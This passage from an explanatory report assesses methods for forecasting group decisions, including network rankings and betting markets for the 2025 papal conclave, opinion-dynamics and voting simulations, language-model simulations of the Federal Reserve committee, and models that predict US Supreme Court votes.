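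### What reporters and markets expected

Most published lists left Prevost out. Local 10's *One of these cardinals could become the new pope* (2025), a gallery of Associated Press photographs from April 30, featured Parolin, Tagle, Ambongo, Matteo Zuppi of Bologna and Péter Erdő of Budapest. According to Wikipedia, some outlets did mention Prevost as a possible compromise candidate.

Some people close to the electors had better information and ignored it. The Public Discourse writer heard one of Prevost's supporters claim before the conclave that he "had the votes", but dismissed this as another rumor because Americans were supposed to be unelectable. *How Pope Leo was elected* (Lamb, 2026) summarizes Piqué and O'Connell's book, which reports that more than twenty cardinals had quietly settled on Prevost as the best candidate, and that the Latin Americans saw him as one of their own, despite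 his passport, because of his years in Peru.

Soda and colleagues set the network ranks of 12 cardinals, from the fuller network, beside their prices on Polymarket.

| Cardinal | Status | Mediation | Coalition building | Polymarket price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parolin | 3 | 6 | 3 | 25.50% |
| Tagle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19.65% |
| Zuppi | 19 | 7 | 25 | 10.15% |
| Pizzaballa | 62 | 83 | 73 | 8.80% |
| Turkson | 12 | 53 | 24 | 7.35% |
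| Erdő | 26 | 12 | 10 | 6.55% |
| Aveline | 60 | 65 | 71 | 4.35% |
| Sarah | 9 | 29 | 18 | 3.20% |
| Grech | 40 | 52 | 53 | 2.30% |
| Ambongo | 81 | 86 | 77 | 1.45% |
| Mendonça | 6 | 17 | 11 | 1.40% |
| Prevost | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.15% |

For the first ten cardinals in the table, the market and status rankings are broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Adding José Tolentino de Mendonça and Prevost, two Vatican officials with low market odds, cuts the correlation to 0.07. The two rankings therefore differ mainly over these two men, and Prevost was elected. But Soda and colleagues drew up the table after the election, so Prevost was certain to be in it.

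With Prevost at 1.15%, the market's log score is 4.47, where lower is better. Giving all 133 electors the same chance scores 4.89, so the market did slightly better than a random guess. It did worse on the Brier score, which penalizes the large probabilities it gave to Parolin and Tagle. Reading the 12 prices as probabilities and spreading the remaining 8% over everyone else gives the market a Brier score of 1.11, compared with 0.99 for the random guess. With one election, whether the market beat a random guess depends on the scoring rule.

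Reports of Prevost's price differ, and at prices this low small differences have a large effect on the log score. CNN reported 1% to 2% on both Kalshi and Polymarket before the white smoke, while Soda and colleagues, following a CNBC report, give less than 1% on Kalshi. The Daily Beast's *Secret conclave exposé reveals who almost beat Leo* describes a bettor who turned $526 into $52,641, or about one cent per contract. CNN reported that someone on Polymarket made $63,683 from a stake of a little over $1,000, or about 1.6 cents per contract. The two markets had separate groups of traders and their prices moved over the two weeks, so there was no single market price. A price of 2% would score 3.91, and a price of 0.3% would score 5.81. Any price below 0.75% scores worse than the lottery. Since "less than 1%" could be above or below 0.75%, Kalshi's log score could be better or worse than the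 lottery's.

When the price is recorded matters even more. Parolin's price jumped when white smoke appeared after only four ballots, because traders assumed that a quick result meant the favorite had won. Almost everyone in the Vatican press room thought the same, according to the excerpt in America. A score based on prices from the hour between the smoke and the announcement would therefore measure guesses about what a short conclave means.

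A forecaster who split half the probability evenly among the 14 names on the printed lists, and the other half among the other 119 electors, would have given Prevost 3.6% and scored 3.33, which is better than the market. Any split that gave the 14 names more than 16% in total would also have beaten the market's 1.15%. But this rule was devised after the result was known. The market was also not far from the lists. It gave about 52% to the five men in the table who also appear in the newspaper's lists (Parolin, Tagle, Aveline, Ambongo and Prevost).

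Soda and colleagues point out that forecasters who used artificial intelligence to process cardinals' speeches also failed to predict Prevost's election. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told CNN that he would expect conclave markets to be among the least accurate because conclaves happen only every decade or two.

### The ranks against the ballots

The final result is one data point. The individual ballots contain more information, because cardinals cast the first one before seeing how anyone else voted. No official record exists, but cardinals sometimes reveal how the voting went.

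The most detailed account is the book by Piqué and O'Connell, *The Election of Pope Leo XIV*. McLellan (2026), in *What a new book tells us about the conclave*, reports that it relies on many unnamed sources and on-the-record interviews. In this account, Erdő led the first ballot. More than 30 men got votes, and only Erdő, Prevost and Parolin got between 20 and 30. Tagle did worse than the press had expected, and Pierbattista Pizzaballa of Jerusalem got one or two votes. The next morning Erdő's support fell, Parolin gained little, Aveline briefly looked like a possible compromise candidate, and Prevost pulled ahead. Prevost won on the fourth ballot with 108 votes, and Parolin came second.

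Other accounts differ from the book. New Daily Compass' *Conclave's three-way race, Prevost was favoured from the start* gives first-ballot totals of 25 for Erdő, 25 for Prevost and 24 for Parolin, which fits the book except that Erdő has no clear lead. Sky News' *How voting for new pontiff unfolded behind closed doors of the conclave* (2025) has Parolin ahead until lunchtime on the second day, with 45 to 55 votes to Prevost's 34 to 44, and reports that Parolin then stepped aside and endorsed Prevost. Vienna.at, an Austrian news site, has Prevost ahead of Parolin by the second ballot. The accounts agree that both men were serious contenders and that Prevost rose quickly. They disagree about how strong Parolin ever was, so his exact total can't be used to test network rankings.

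On the broad pattern, the network has a mixed record:

- It ranked Prevost and Parolin high, and both got more than 20 votes at the start.
- It ranked Pizzaballa 62nd or lower on every measure, and he got almost none. The market had him fourth, at 8.8%, so the network was clearly better here.
- It ranked Tagle first or second on everything, and he disappointed.
- It ranked Erdő 26th for status, and he led. The market had him sixth.
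- It ranked Aveline 60th or lower, and he was briefly in contention.

Coalition building, the measure with the vaguest definition, fits the first ballot best. Parolin ranked third on this measure, Prevost eighth and Erdő tenth, in both the draft and the journal version. Three electors picked at random would all be in the top ten only about once in 3,200 tries, but this comparison is too easy because Parolin and Erdő were on nearly every reporter's list. The coalition list published in the newspaper contained none of the three.

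Public Discourse gives other examples of misleading ranks. Robert Sarah ranked ninth for status but was nearly 80 and lacked the support of his fellow Africans. Víctor Fernández, who ran the Vatican's doctrine department, ranked high for status and mediation but was not widely respected by the electors. Mario Grech ranked 40th or lower on every measure but still got votes, which the article attributes to the traveling and handshaking he did as organizer of a recent worldwide Church consultation.

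Some influences on the vote came too late for any committee list to capture. Piqué had written that Francis did not want Parolin to succeed him, and the article circulated among Latin American cardinals who had believed the opposite. A video of Tagle singing John Lennon's "Imagine" put off some of his supporters. Luck also played a part inside the chapel, where a lottery picks the cardinals who read the votes aloud. It picked Erdő for the first ballot, and his voice weakened as he read, so some of his colleagues thought he looked very old. For the next two ballots it picked Prevost, who impressed his audience by staying calm as he read his own name again and again. If those stories are right, even a perfect ranking made on May 6 would have left the winner uncertain.

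The reported coalition behind Prevost fits the idea of a mediator. Vienna.at reported that conservatives hoped he would restore order after Francis's unpredictable style of government, while Piqué and O'Connell describe him as the choice of those who wanted to continue Francis's work. But the newspaper lists put him outside the top five mediators. His Latin American support came from his years in Peru, which a network of Vatican committees does not include.

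### What 2005 and 2013 would add

The same method could be tested on earlier conclaves, but Soda and colleagues did not do this, and there seems to be no published ranking of the cardinals of 2005 or 2013 that uses it. Their release before the 2025 vote only describes what they would expect it to show. Benedict XVI, elected in 2005 as Joseph Ratzinger, was at the center of the Vatican's theological administration. Francis, elected in 2013 as Jorge Bergoglio of Buenos Aires, was on the margins of the network, "as the model would have shown at the time". By their own estimate, the method would have missed one of the last three popes.

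This miss should not count heavily against the method. A method that ranks the winner first 20% of the time fails in four elections out of five, so a failure is only slightly less likely under a good method than under a useless one. A success in 2005 would also be weak evidence, because Ratzinger was famous and a network was hardly needed to identify him as a contender.

The ballots would be more useful, since leaked accounts exist for both years. Bergoglio was on the margins of the network, yet he came second in 2005 and won in 2013. In 2005, according to an anonymous cardinal's diary recounted by the Catholic Herald, Ratzinger received 47 votes on the first ballot and Bergoglio 10. Bergoglio rose to 40 on the third ballot, enough to block Ratzinger, according to Christian Century's *Argentine was challenger to Benedict* (2005). In 2013, according to Public Discourse, Angelo Scola of Milan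 led the first ballot, he and Marc Ouellet of Canada split the conservative vote for four rounds, and Bergoglio won on the fifth.

Experts did not do well in 2013 either. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, recalled that many outlets had profiled up to 20 candidates and were still nervous about missing the winner. But the simple rule of looking at the runner-up from the previous conclave pointed to Bergoglio. Thavis (2013), in *An Argentine cardinal who's quietly drawing attention*, applied it before the conclave began, using the leaked 2005 tallies. The rule needs no network. It was no help in 2025, because Scola, the runner-up in 2013, was over 80.

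A proper test would fix one ranking method in advance, including the measure, the treatment of past posts and the weight on age, then apply it to the committee lists as they stood in April 2005 and March 2013. It would compare the ranks with the first-ballot votes, the winner and a simple count of each man's Vatican posts. This could show whether the method that ranked Prevost first also ranks Bergoglio near the bottom, and whether committee ties would have identified any of the men who got early votes, but two more elections could not establish that the method works.

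## Simulating how votes shift from one ballot to the next

A network ranking gives each cardinal a score before the voting starts, and that score doesn't change as support shifts between ballots. In the fullest account of the 2025 conclave, the cardinal who led the first ballot had lost support by the next morning. Some researchers therefore simulate how members change their minds, using members' ties or similar data to set who influences whom.

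### Members who average one another's opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest model of this kind in 1974. Each member's opinion is a number, say from 0 (firmly against a proposal) to 1 (firmly for it). In every round, each member's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

x(i, t+1) = Σⱼ w(i,j) × x(j, t)

Here w(i,j) is the weight that member i puts on member j's opinion. Each member's weights, including the one on their own opinion, add up to 1. Take three members:

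| Member | Starting opinion | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first round A moves to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, B to 0.54 and C to 0.22. After the second round they are at 0.75, 0.58 and 0.35, and eventually all three settle at 0.64. If every member above 0.5 votes yes, the proposal then passes unanimously, although two of the three opposed it at the start.

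With these weights, the final opinion is always 4/7 of A's starting opinion plus 2/7 of B's and 1/7 of C's. These shares are a form of eigenvector centrality, because a member's share is large when members with large shares listen to that member. So if DeGroot's assumptions hold, centrality measures influence. A forecaster still has to know what the influential members initially think. For example, if A and C swap starting opinions, everyone ends at 0.30 and the proposal fails.

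DeGroot's members end up agreeing completely unless some of them are cut off from the rest, but real committees often split. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen allowed for this by letting each member hold on to part of their original opinion:

x(i, t+1) = s(i) × Σⱼ w(i,j) × x(j, t) + (1 − s(i)) × x(i, 0)

The number s(i) measures how open member i is to persuasion, and setting it to 1 gives DeGroot's model again. If s(i) is 0.5 for all three members, their opinions settle at 0.83, 0.48 and 0.21, and the proposal fails by two votes to one. If it is 0.6, B's opinion settles at 0.51 and the proposal passes by two votes to one. The members' relationships and starting opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how stubborn the members are, which nobody outside a secretive body can measure.

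### A well-connected minority on a board

To use these models on a real body, a forecaster has to estimate how much weight members give each other's views. Battiston, Bonabeau and Weisbuch (2003), in *Decision making dynamics in corporate boards*, based the weights on shared board seats, assuming that two directors who also sit together on an outside board take each other's views more seriously.

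In their model each director is for a proposal by the chief executive (+1) or against it (−1), and the chief executive always votes for it. At each step one director, picked at random, adds up everyone's opinions, v(j), counting each one once for every board the two directors share:

h(i) = Σⱼ J(i,j) × v(j)

J(i,j) is the number of shared boards, including the present one. The director then votes yes with probability

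e^(βh) / (e^(βh) + e^(−βh))

If β is 0 this is a coin toss, and if β is large the director nearly always follows the total.

Suppose ten directors split five to five, and two of the supporters, A and B, also sit together on another board. Under the model's rules, A counts both B's opinion and A's own twice. The other three supporters add 3 and the five opponents subtract 5, so A's total is 2 + 2 + 3 − 5 = +2. A will probably stay in favor, and so will B. All the others get a total of 0 and might go either way. The board is more likely to move toward A and B's side because they are less likely to switch than their colleagues.

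Battiston and colleagues ran the model on the boards of the largest US companies in 1999. Of 821 boards, 321 had at least two directors who also served together elsewhere. They call such directors a lobby. A lobby's "force" is the sum of the weighted opinions that its members receive from one another, divided by the square of the board's size. When a board started evenly divided, the probability of approval rose roughly linearly with the force. If the lobby began on the chief executive's side, 40% of these boards had at least a 75% chance of approving the proposal. In another version, directors speak one at a time, and the lobby has more influence if its members speak first.

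These results show what a connected minority could do if directors behaved as the model assumes. Battiston and colleagues did not compare the simulations with any real board vote. They had no estimate of β and set it to 4, partly because simulated boards then reach near-unanimity after about three contributions per director, which they considered realistic. The model also treats a shared board as a source of influence, although two directors may share boards because they already think alike.

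### Affinity and imitation among the cardinals

*Complex totopapa* (Antonioni, Re Fiorentin and Valdano, 2025), named after the Italian guessing game about the next pope, models the 2025 conclave from what the cardinals had said. The paper contains a forecast written before the conclave opened and a review added after it ended.

The simulation started with published profiles of 135 eligible cardinals, from which ChatGPT summarized each man's position on four topics: gay and transgender Catholics, consultation in Church government, migration and poverty, and relations with other religions. A smaller language model, trained to judge how close two texts are in meaning, then scored every pair of cardinals on each topic. These similarity scores, S(i,j), take the place of the committee ties used in a network ranking.

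On the first simulated ballot, cardinal i votes for j with a probability proportional to S(i,j) raised to the power γ. A larger γ concentrates votes on the closest matches. On later ballots the probability is proportional to

[(1 − ω) × affinity + ω × imitation]^γ

Affinity is i's similarity to j as a share of i's total similarity to all the electors. Imitation measures how many of the people similar to i voted for j on the last ballot, giving more weight to those who are more similar. The number ω sets the balance between the two.

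A cardinal choosing among three candidates might have affinities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The men he resembles mostly voted for the third candidate, so his imitation scores are 10%, 20% and 70%. With ω at 0.5, the mixture is 30%, 25% and 45%. Raising these to the power γ = 2 and rescaling them gives 25%, 18% and 57%, so he is most likely to vote for the candidate he liked least.

Antonioni and colleagues tried values of γ from 1.5 to 4 and of ω from 0.25 to 1, and simulated 10,000 conclaves for each combination. They discarded combinations in which more than 1% of the conclaves failed to elect anyone. Most of the remaining simulated conclaves took between 4 and 10 ballots, while the real ones in 2005, 2013 and 2025 took four or five. With the four topics weighted equally, Pietro Parolin won most often, followed by Stephen Brislin of Johannesburg, Luis Antonio Tagle and José Tolentino de Mendonça.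 Matteo Zuppi was the favorite when only migration and poverty counted, and Brislin was the favorite when only Church government counted.

The model gave Robert Prevost little chance, partly because the researchers manually limited first-ballot votes to 19 cardinals, and he was not among them. The other 116 could receive votes later, but only through affinity, since nobody had voted for them yet. When ω is 1, the model has no affinity term, so they could never receive a vote.

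After the election, Antonioni and colleagues added Prevost to the list and ran the simulations again. He still had no substantial chance when all the topics counted, although he came a close second when relations with other religions alone decided the vote. His scores on the other three topics were near the center, so extreme positions do not explain the result. The model included no information about his years in Peru or his standing in the Vatican. Antonioni and colleagues had tried to include geography but got mostly noise. They describe the project as a fun exercise, not intended as a scientific study, and they had no past conclaves on which to test the voting rule.

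### When voters follow the last count

Crokidakis (2025), in *When cardinals strategize*, dropped the texts and the real names. In his simulation, 133 voters start by each picking one of ten anonymous candidates at random. If nobody reaches two thirds, the voters revise their choices under three rules:

- With probability p, a voter copies a randomly chosen colleague.
- With probability q, a voter switches to whoever led the last ballot.
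- A voter whose candidate got under 5% of the votes switches to the leader.

In the run he prints, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, Candidate 6 leads Candidate 7 by 19 votes to 18 on the first ballot and by 44 to 15 on the second. Candidate 6 wins on the fourth ballot with 97 votes. The entire difference between the two men stems from one randomly cast vote.

In the simulation, raising q, which strengthens the preference for front-runners, sharply cuts the number of ballots. Elections take longer in a second version that divides voters and candidates into conservatives and progressives. In that version, conservative candidates almost never win when conservatives make up less than 40% of the voters.

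Crokidakis also reports good agreement with the length of eight conclaves from 1939 to 2025, but he chose a separate value of q for each conclave to match its number of ballots, so the close fit is no surprise. The values range from 0.05 for 1958, which took eleven ballots, to 0.40 for 1939, which took three. The seven values before 2025 average 0.20, close to the 0.25 that fits 2025, but they vary so much that they would have been little help in predicting its length. The model also could not have predicted Prevost's election, because its candidates do not represent particular people.

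The 5% rule also fits the reported ballots badly. In 2025 more than 30 men received votes on the first ballot, and most must have had fewer than the seven votes needed to reach 5%. Under the rule, all of those men's supporters would have switched to the leader. In the most detailed account, the leader was Péter Erdő, and his support fell.

Benjamini, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Conclave Process*, studied a model simple enough for mathematical proof. There are n cardinals, and each can vote for any of the n. On every ballot, the probability of voting for a candidate is proportional to his previous count raised to a power α:

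P(vote for i) = count(i)^α / Σⱼ count(j)^α

Everyone starts with a count of 1, so the first ballot is completely random. The process stops when one man has all the votes, but stopping at two thirds makes little difference when α is above 1.

The power α determines how fast a lead grows. If two candidates have 30 and 25 votes, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.2. On the next ballot his expected advantage is 1.2 to the power α. If α is 2, the factor grows to about 1.4, 2.1, 4.3 and 18 over the next four ballots. If α is 1.3, it has only reached 1.7 by then. (This ignores the random variation on each ballot, which can reverse a small lead.)

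Benjamini and colleagues proved the following results, each with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of voters grows:

| Power α | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The election takes a number of ballots that grows exponentially with the number of voters |
| From 1.26 to 1.41 | The leader after the third ballot wins |
| From 1.41 to 2 | The leader after the second ballot wins, and he did not lead the first |
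| Above 2 | Whoever led the first ballot, or one of those tied for the lead, wins |

When α is exactly 1, the number of ballots is roughly proportional to the number of voters. When α is above 1, the number of ballots grows so slowly that even ten billion voters would finish in a few.

When voters follow the last count closely, luck on the first ballot can outweigh a candidate's initial advantage. Suppose a forecaster correctly works out from the network that each of 133 voters has a 20% chance of starting with candidate A and a 17% chance of starting with B. If they choose independently, B still leads A on the first ballot about 26% of the time, and if α is above 2, that lead will tend to grow. The forecaster should therefore still give B a substantial chance, and should spread the probabilities more widely if voters are likely to follow the leader.

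Luck matters less in a real conclave than in the theorem, where voters start with no preferences. With 133 voters and 133 candidates, the theorem's first-ballot leader typically has only four or five votes. First-ballot leaders in real conclaves have started with 20 or more, which is better evidence of support. The results hold only for large electorates, and Benjamini and colleagues note that convergence is slow, so 133 voters may be too few for the thresholds to be sharp.

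The leaked accounts suggest cardinals don't simply follow the first leader. Joseph Ratzinger led the first ballot in 2005 and won, but Angelo Scola led in 2013 and lost, as did Erdő in the fullest account of 2025. That would fit an α below 2, or voters who first supported a man as a courtesy and then looked for someone who could win.

### Committees played by language models

Researchers can give a language model a member's speeches and tell it to argue and vote as that member would. Most of this work concerns the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve voters who set the main US interest rate. The committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, at which it raises the rate, cuts it or leaves it unchanged ("holds"). Its members leave a long public record.

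*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the meeting in five stages, with language models as the members. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniFed was right 75% of the time on meetings from 2018. FedSight AI has three voting agents, which represent types of member rather than individuals. The table compares it with three other systems.

| Study | Meetings | Right | Right if always "hold" |
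|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 16, from 2023–24 | 15 | 9 |
| Takano and colleagues | 60, selected from 2000–25 | 31 | 30 |
| Helm and Dassori | 32, from 2022–25 | 22 | 15 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218, from 2000 to June 2026 | 198 | 144 |

There are reasons to be cautious about the score of 15 out of 16, even though the one miss was only about the size of a change. The agents saw the odds implied by financial markets, but Hou and colleagues compared their system only with earlier models and a simple regression, not with those odds alone. The system was also the best of three versions tried on the same 16 meetings, and the other two each got 14 right. Six of the meetings took place before the language model's training data ended, so the model may have read about the results.

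*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) set a harder test by keeping only meetings whose decision differed from those at the meetings before and after, so repeating the last decision would have been wrong every time. Seven agents, ranging from strongly in favor of raising rates to strongly in favor of cutting them, debated for up to ten rounds. They were right 31 times, one more than if they had always predicted a hold. The debate helped a little: the share of cases the agents identified correctly, averaged across the three outcomes, rose from 42% before debating to 47% after.

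In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 members separately, without simulating a debate. They gave a language model each member's past statements, asked the simulated member about current conditions, and averaged how much the answers favored higher rates. A classifier that predicted decisions from this average was right at 69% of meetings, while repeating the previous decision was right at 78%. The classifier correctly predicted two of the seven changes in decision, all of which the repetition rule missed by definition, but it never correctly predicted a cut. An index built from the chair alone was right as often as one built from all 17 members.

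That result suggests that modeling each member separately adds little for a committee that rarely splits. Similarly, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) found that discussion among simulated members did not improve the forecast. Its twelve agents receive biographies, speeches and the economic data available at the time, form private opinions, discuss them in two rounds, and vote on the chair's proposal. The system got the direction of the decision right at 91% of meetings, compared with 93% for a simple voting formula applied to the same private opinions without discussion. Removing either the chair's opening remarks or the first round of discussion raised dissent by about 40% but did not significantly change accuracy.

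Membership mattered much more in an experiment on an imagined period of high inflation and rising unemployment. After four meetings, the rate was 1.68 percentage points higher when four of the twelve members were replaced with past officials who favored high rates than when they were replaced with past officials who favored low ones. In a separate experiment, changing the chair made almost no difference. These are predictions about simulated officials, and no historical record can confirm them, because the real committee never faces the same economy with two different memberships.

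The test goes back to 2000, so the language model may be recalling decisions from its training data. When asked directly, it could state the decision at 97% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation doesn't rely on this knowledge, because its average error was 8.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before the end of the training data and 9.1 in the 22 meetings after it. But those later meetings were easy to predict. The rate fell by 175 basis points in total, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of only 8.0.

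The few forecasts made in advance have had mixed results. According to George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, Sinclair ran a version hours before the July 2025 meeting, and the simulated committee held the rate, as the real one did. Before finishing the system, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June 2026, but the committee held both times. The finished system gets both meetings right, but only after the fact. From July 2026 onward, they planned to publish a frozen forecast in the week before each meeting, alongside the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket.

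## Predicting judges' votes from past agreement

Cardinals burn their ballots, so nobody can check a simulated conclave against a long record of real votes. Many courts, however, publish every judge's vote in every case. Researchers can use these votes to build a network in which two judges have a strong tie if they usually vote the same way.

Most of this research concerns the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices hear appeals during a yearly term that runs from October to early summer. Each justice votes either to reverse the lower court's ruling, which favors the petitioner (the party that appealed), or to affirm it. The Court chooses its own cases and tends to pick rulings that some justices think are wrong, so in recent decades it has reversed roughly two rulings in three. A useful forecast therefore has to be more accurate than always predicting "reverse".

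### Sorting judges and cases into blocks

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, asked how well an algorithm with no knowledge of the law could fill in one justice's missing vote. They used a stochastic block model, which sorts justices and cases into groups and predicts a vote from those groups alone.

Suppose a court has four judges and has decided four cases. In a fifth case we know every vote except Judge A's. "Yes" is a vote for the petitioner.

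| Judge | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | ? |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The calculation starts with one possible grouping, say judges {A,B} and {C,D}, and cases {1,2,5} and {3,4}. Each pairing of a judge group with a case group is a block. A's missing vote falls in the block of A and B's votes on cases 1, 2 and 5. That block has r = 5 known votes, of which l = 5 are yes. The estimated chance that A votes yes is

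(l + 1) / (r + 2) = 6/7, or 86%

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from certainty when there are only a few votes to go on.

The next step is to give the grouping a weight, e^(−H), that depends on how well it fits the whole record:

H = Σ [ln(r + 1) + ln C(r, l)], summed over all the blocks

Here C(r, l) is the number of ways to choose l votes out of r. It is smallest when a block is unanimous, so groupings with nearly unanimous blocks get large weights. The ln(r + 1) term lowers the weight of groupings that split the record into many blocks. The grouping above has a weight of 1 in 1,050. Putting all the judges in one group and all the cases in another gives a single block with 9 yes votes out of 19 and a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million, so that grouping contributes very little.

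Finally, the model averages the estimates from every possible grouping according to their weights:

p(A votes yes) = (1/Z) Σ [(l + 1) / (r + 2)] × e^(−H)

The sum runs over all groupings, l and r describe the block that contains the missing vote, and Z is the total of the weights. Four judges can be grouped in 15 ways and five cases in 52, which makes 780 combinations. Averaging over all of them gives A a 75% chance of voting yes. A forecaster who followed the majority of the other judges would predict no, because C and D outnumber B.

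There are far too many ways to group nine justices and 150 cases to list them all, so Guimerà and Sales-Pardo sampled groupings at random, with probability proportional to their weight. Averaging over the sampled groupings lets the model represent a justice who sides with one set of colleagues on federal power and another on civil rights.

### What the block model got right, and what it had to know

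Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the model on the first 150 "simple" cases of each Court from 1953 to 2004, counting a new Court whenever the membership changed. In a simple case, all nine justices took part, each joined the majority or dissented, and the Court issued a signed opinion. The model predicted each justice's vote from the Court's earlier cases and the other eight votes in the same case.

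| Cases | Block model | Following the majority of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| All simple cases | 83% | 71% |
| At least two dissenters | 73% | 53% |
| Decided 5–4 | 77% | 28% |

The rule's 28% accuracy follows from arithmetic. For each of the five justices in the majority, the other eight split 4–4, so the rule guesses at random. For each of the four dissenters, the other eight split 5–3 against the dissenter's vote, so the rule is always wrong. It therefore gets half of five ninths of the votes right, or 28%. Random guessing would get 50%, which is a fairer comparison for the model's 77%.

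The block model's gain over the majority rule comes from stable coalitions. When Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes among the justices within each case, keeping the totals the same, the model's accuracy fell to 71%, level with the majority rule.

However, the model needs the other eight votes in the same case. The Court announces all nine together, so the model cannot forecast a vote in advance. Unless the other eight votes split 4–4, they already settle who wins. The 83% therefore measures how regular the justices' coalitions are, and is weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast a ruling.

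Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare their 83% accuracy with the 67.9% that legal experts achieved on the 2002 term. They acknowledge that a direct comparison isn't straightforward, but this understates the problem, because the experts made their forecasts before the Court had heard the cases and without knowing any of the votes. Even the majority rule scores higher than the experts, at 71%, when it is given the other eight votes.

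The method could still help a forecaster who learns some votes early, as anyone in the room could when the FDA's panelists voted aloud in turn. Past agreement also shows which judges tend to vote together, and this affects the odds of each outcome for the whole court.

### Judges on a line

The older way to summarize agreement is an ideal-point model, which places each judge on a line, usually running from liberal to conservative. The chance that judge i votes to reverse in case k is

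F(b(k) × x(i) − a(k))

where x(i) is the judge's position, a(k) and b(k) describe the case, and F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose three judges stand at −1, 0 and 1, and a case has a = 1 and b = 2. With the common logistic curve, their chances of voting to reverse are 5%, 27% and 73%. In another case b might be negative, and then the judge at −1 would be the likeliest to reverse.

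*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a model of this type to place 15 justices and 32 AI language models on one line. The justices' votes came from about 1,400 cases decided between 2006 and 2026. In the Martin–Quinn scores, the best-known estimates of justices' positions, a justice's position can change over time.

A line can represent only coalitions of neighbors. If a liberal and a conservative regularly join forces against the center, no ordering of the judges fits well. A network can represent such alliances, and they aren't rare, since the most common five-justice coalition produced fewer than half of the 5–4 decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens illustrates the difference. He was the easiest justice for the legal experts to predict because he usually voted liberal, but he was fairly hard to predict with the block model because he did not consistently vote with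 the same colleagues.

An agreement network can also correct ties inferred from biographies. Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh went to the same high school, clerked for the same Supreme Court justice in the same term, and were appointed by the same president. A network built from careers, like the one for the cardinals, would have given them one of the strongest ties on the Court. But according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, they were on the same side in only 50% of closely divided cases in 2025.

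Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their network model with the majority rule and not with an ideal-point model, so their results don't show how much more accurate a network is. Both kinds of model are also limited as forecasts because they use the votes in a case to estimate a(k) and b(k) or to assign the case to a group. Forecasting a new case therefore requires other evidence about what kind of case it is.

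### Do judges influence one another?

Holden, Keane and Lilley (2021), in *Peer Effects on the United States Supreme Court*, used nearly every decision since 1946 to try to separate influence among the justices from similarity in their views. They looked at cases that a justice missed through illness or a conflict of interest, which left the others voting among a different set of colleagues. They also drew on justices' reluctance to overturn a lower court they once sat on, which shifts their votes for a reason that shouldn't matter to their colleagues. If the colleagues' votes shift too, influence is the likely explanation.

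Their model predicted that replacing Ruth Bader Ginsburg with Amy Coney Barrett would make each of the other justices 4.7 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively, assuming that Barrett's views resembled those of Antonin Scalia, for whom she had clerked. That adds about 0.38 conservative votes per case on top of Barrett's own. The effect is several times larger than that of the seating lottery in Iceland's parliament, but this seems plausible because the nine justices discuss every case together. However, absences are not perfectly random, since a justice who owns shares, for example, will miss business cases more often than others.

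If justices influence one another, a new appointment changes how the other eight vote. Agreement measured before the appointment then predicts their votes less accurately, just when forecasters most want predictions.

### The 2002 contest between a model and legal experts

The clearest advance forecasts of court rulings come from a contest to predict the US Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term (Martin, Quinn and colleagues 2004, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*). Before the Court heard each case, the researchers posted forecasts on a website from a statistical model and from legal experts, 83 of whom took part in the contest.

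The model used all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. For each justice it built a classification tree, a series of questions that ends in a predicted vote. The questions drew on six facts, such as which lower court had ruled, who the two sides were, and whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked at the Court. They predicted cases in their own fields and could use any information.

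| Forecaster | Case outcomes right | Individual votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 400 of 600 (66.7%) |
| Experts | 101 of 171 (59.1%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The experts did slightly better on votes and much worse on outcomes because they misjudged the justices in the middle. They were most accurate for the most liberal and most conservative justices and least accurate for Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case helped a little, as it was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven.

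The model's method was too crude to distinguish between two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one concerning the law school and the other undergraduates. The cases matched on all six characteristics the model used, so its decision tree for O'Connor forecast a vote to reverse in both, which was correct only in the undergraduate case. The experts clearly outperformed the model on technical questions of court procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly forecast a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal.

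The model also used ties between the justices. Stiglitz (2026), who rebuilt it for *The Predictable Court*, notes that it used the predicted votes of some justices to predict those of others. Unlike the block model, this method doesn't need the justices' actual votes, so it works before a ruling. Stiglitz dropped the ties because they are hard to use when the membership keeps changing. How much they improved the predictions is unknown.

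One term with 68 cases is too little evidence to show whether models generally predict better than experts, and Martin and colleagues warn that the differences may not hold in later terms.

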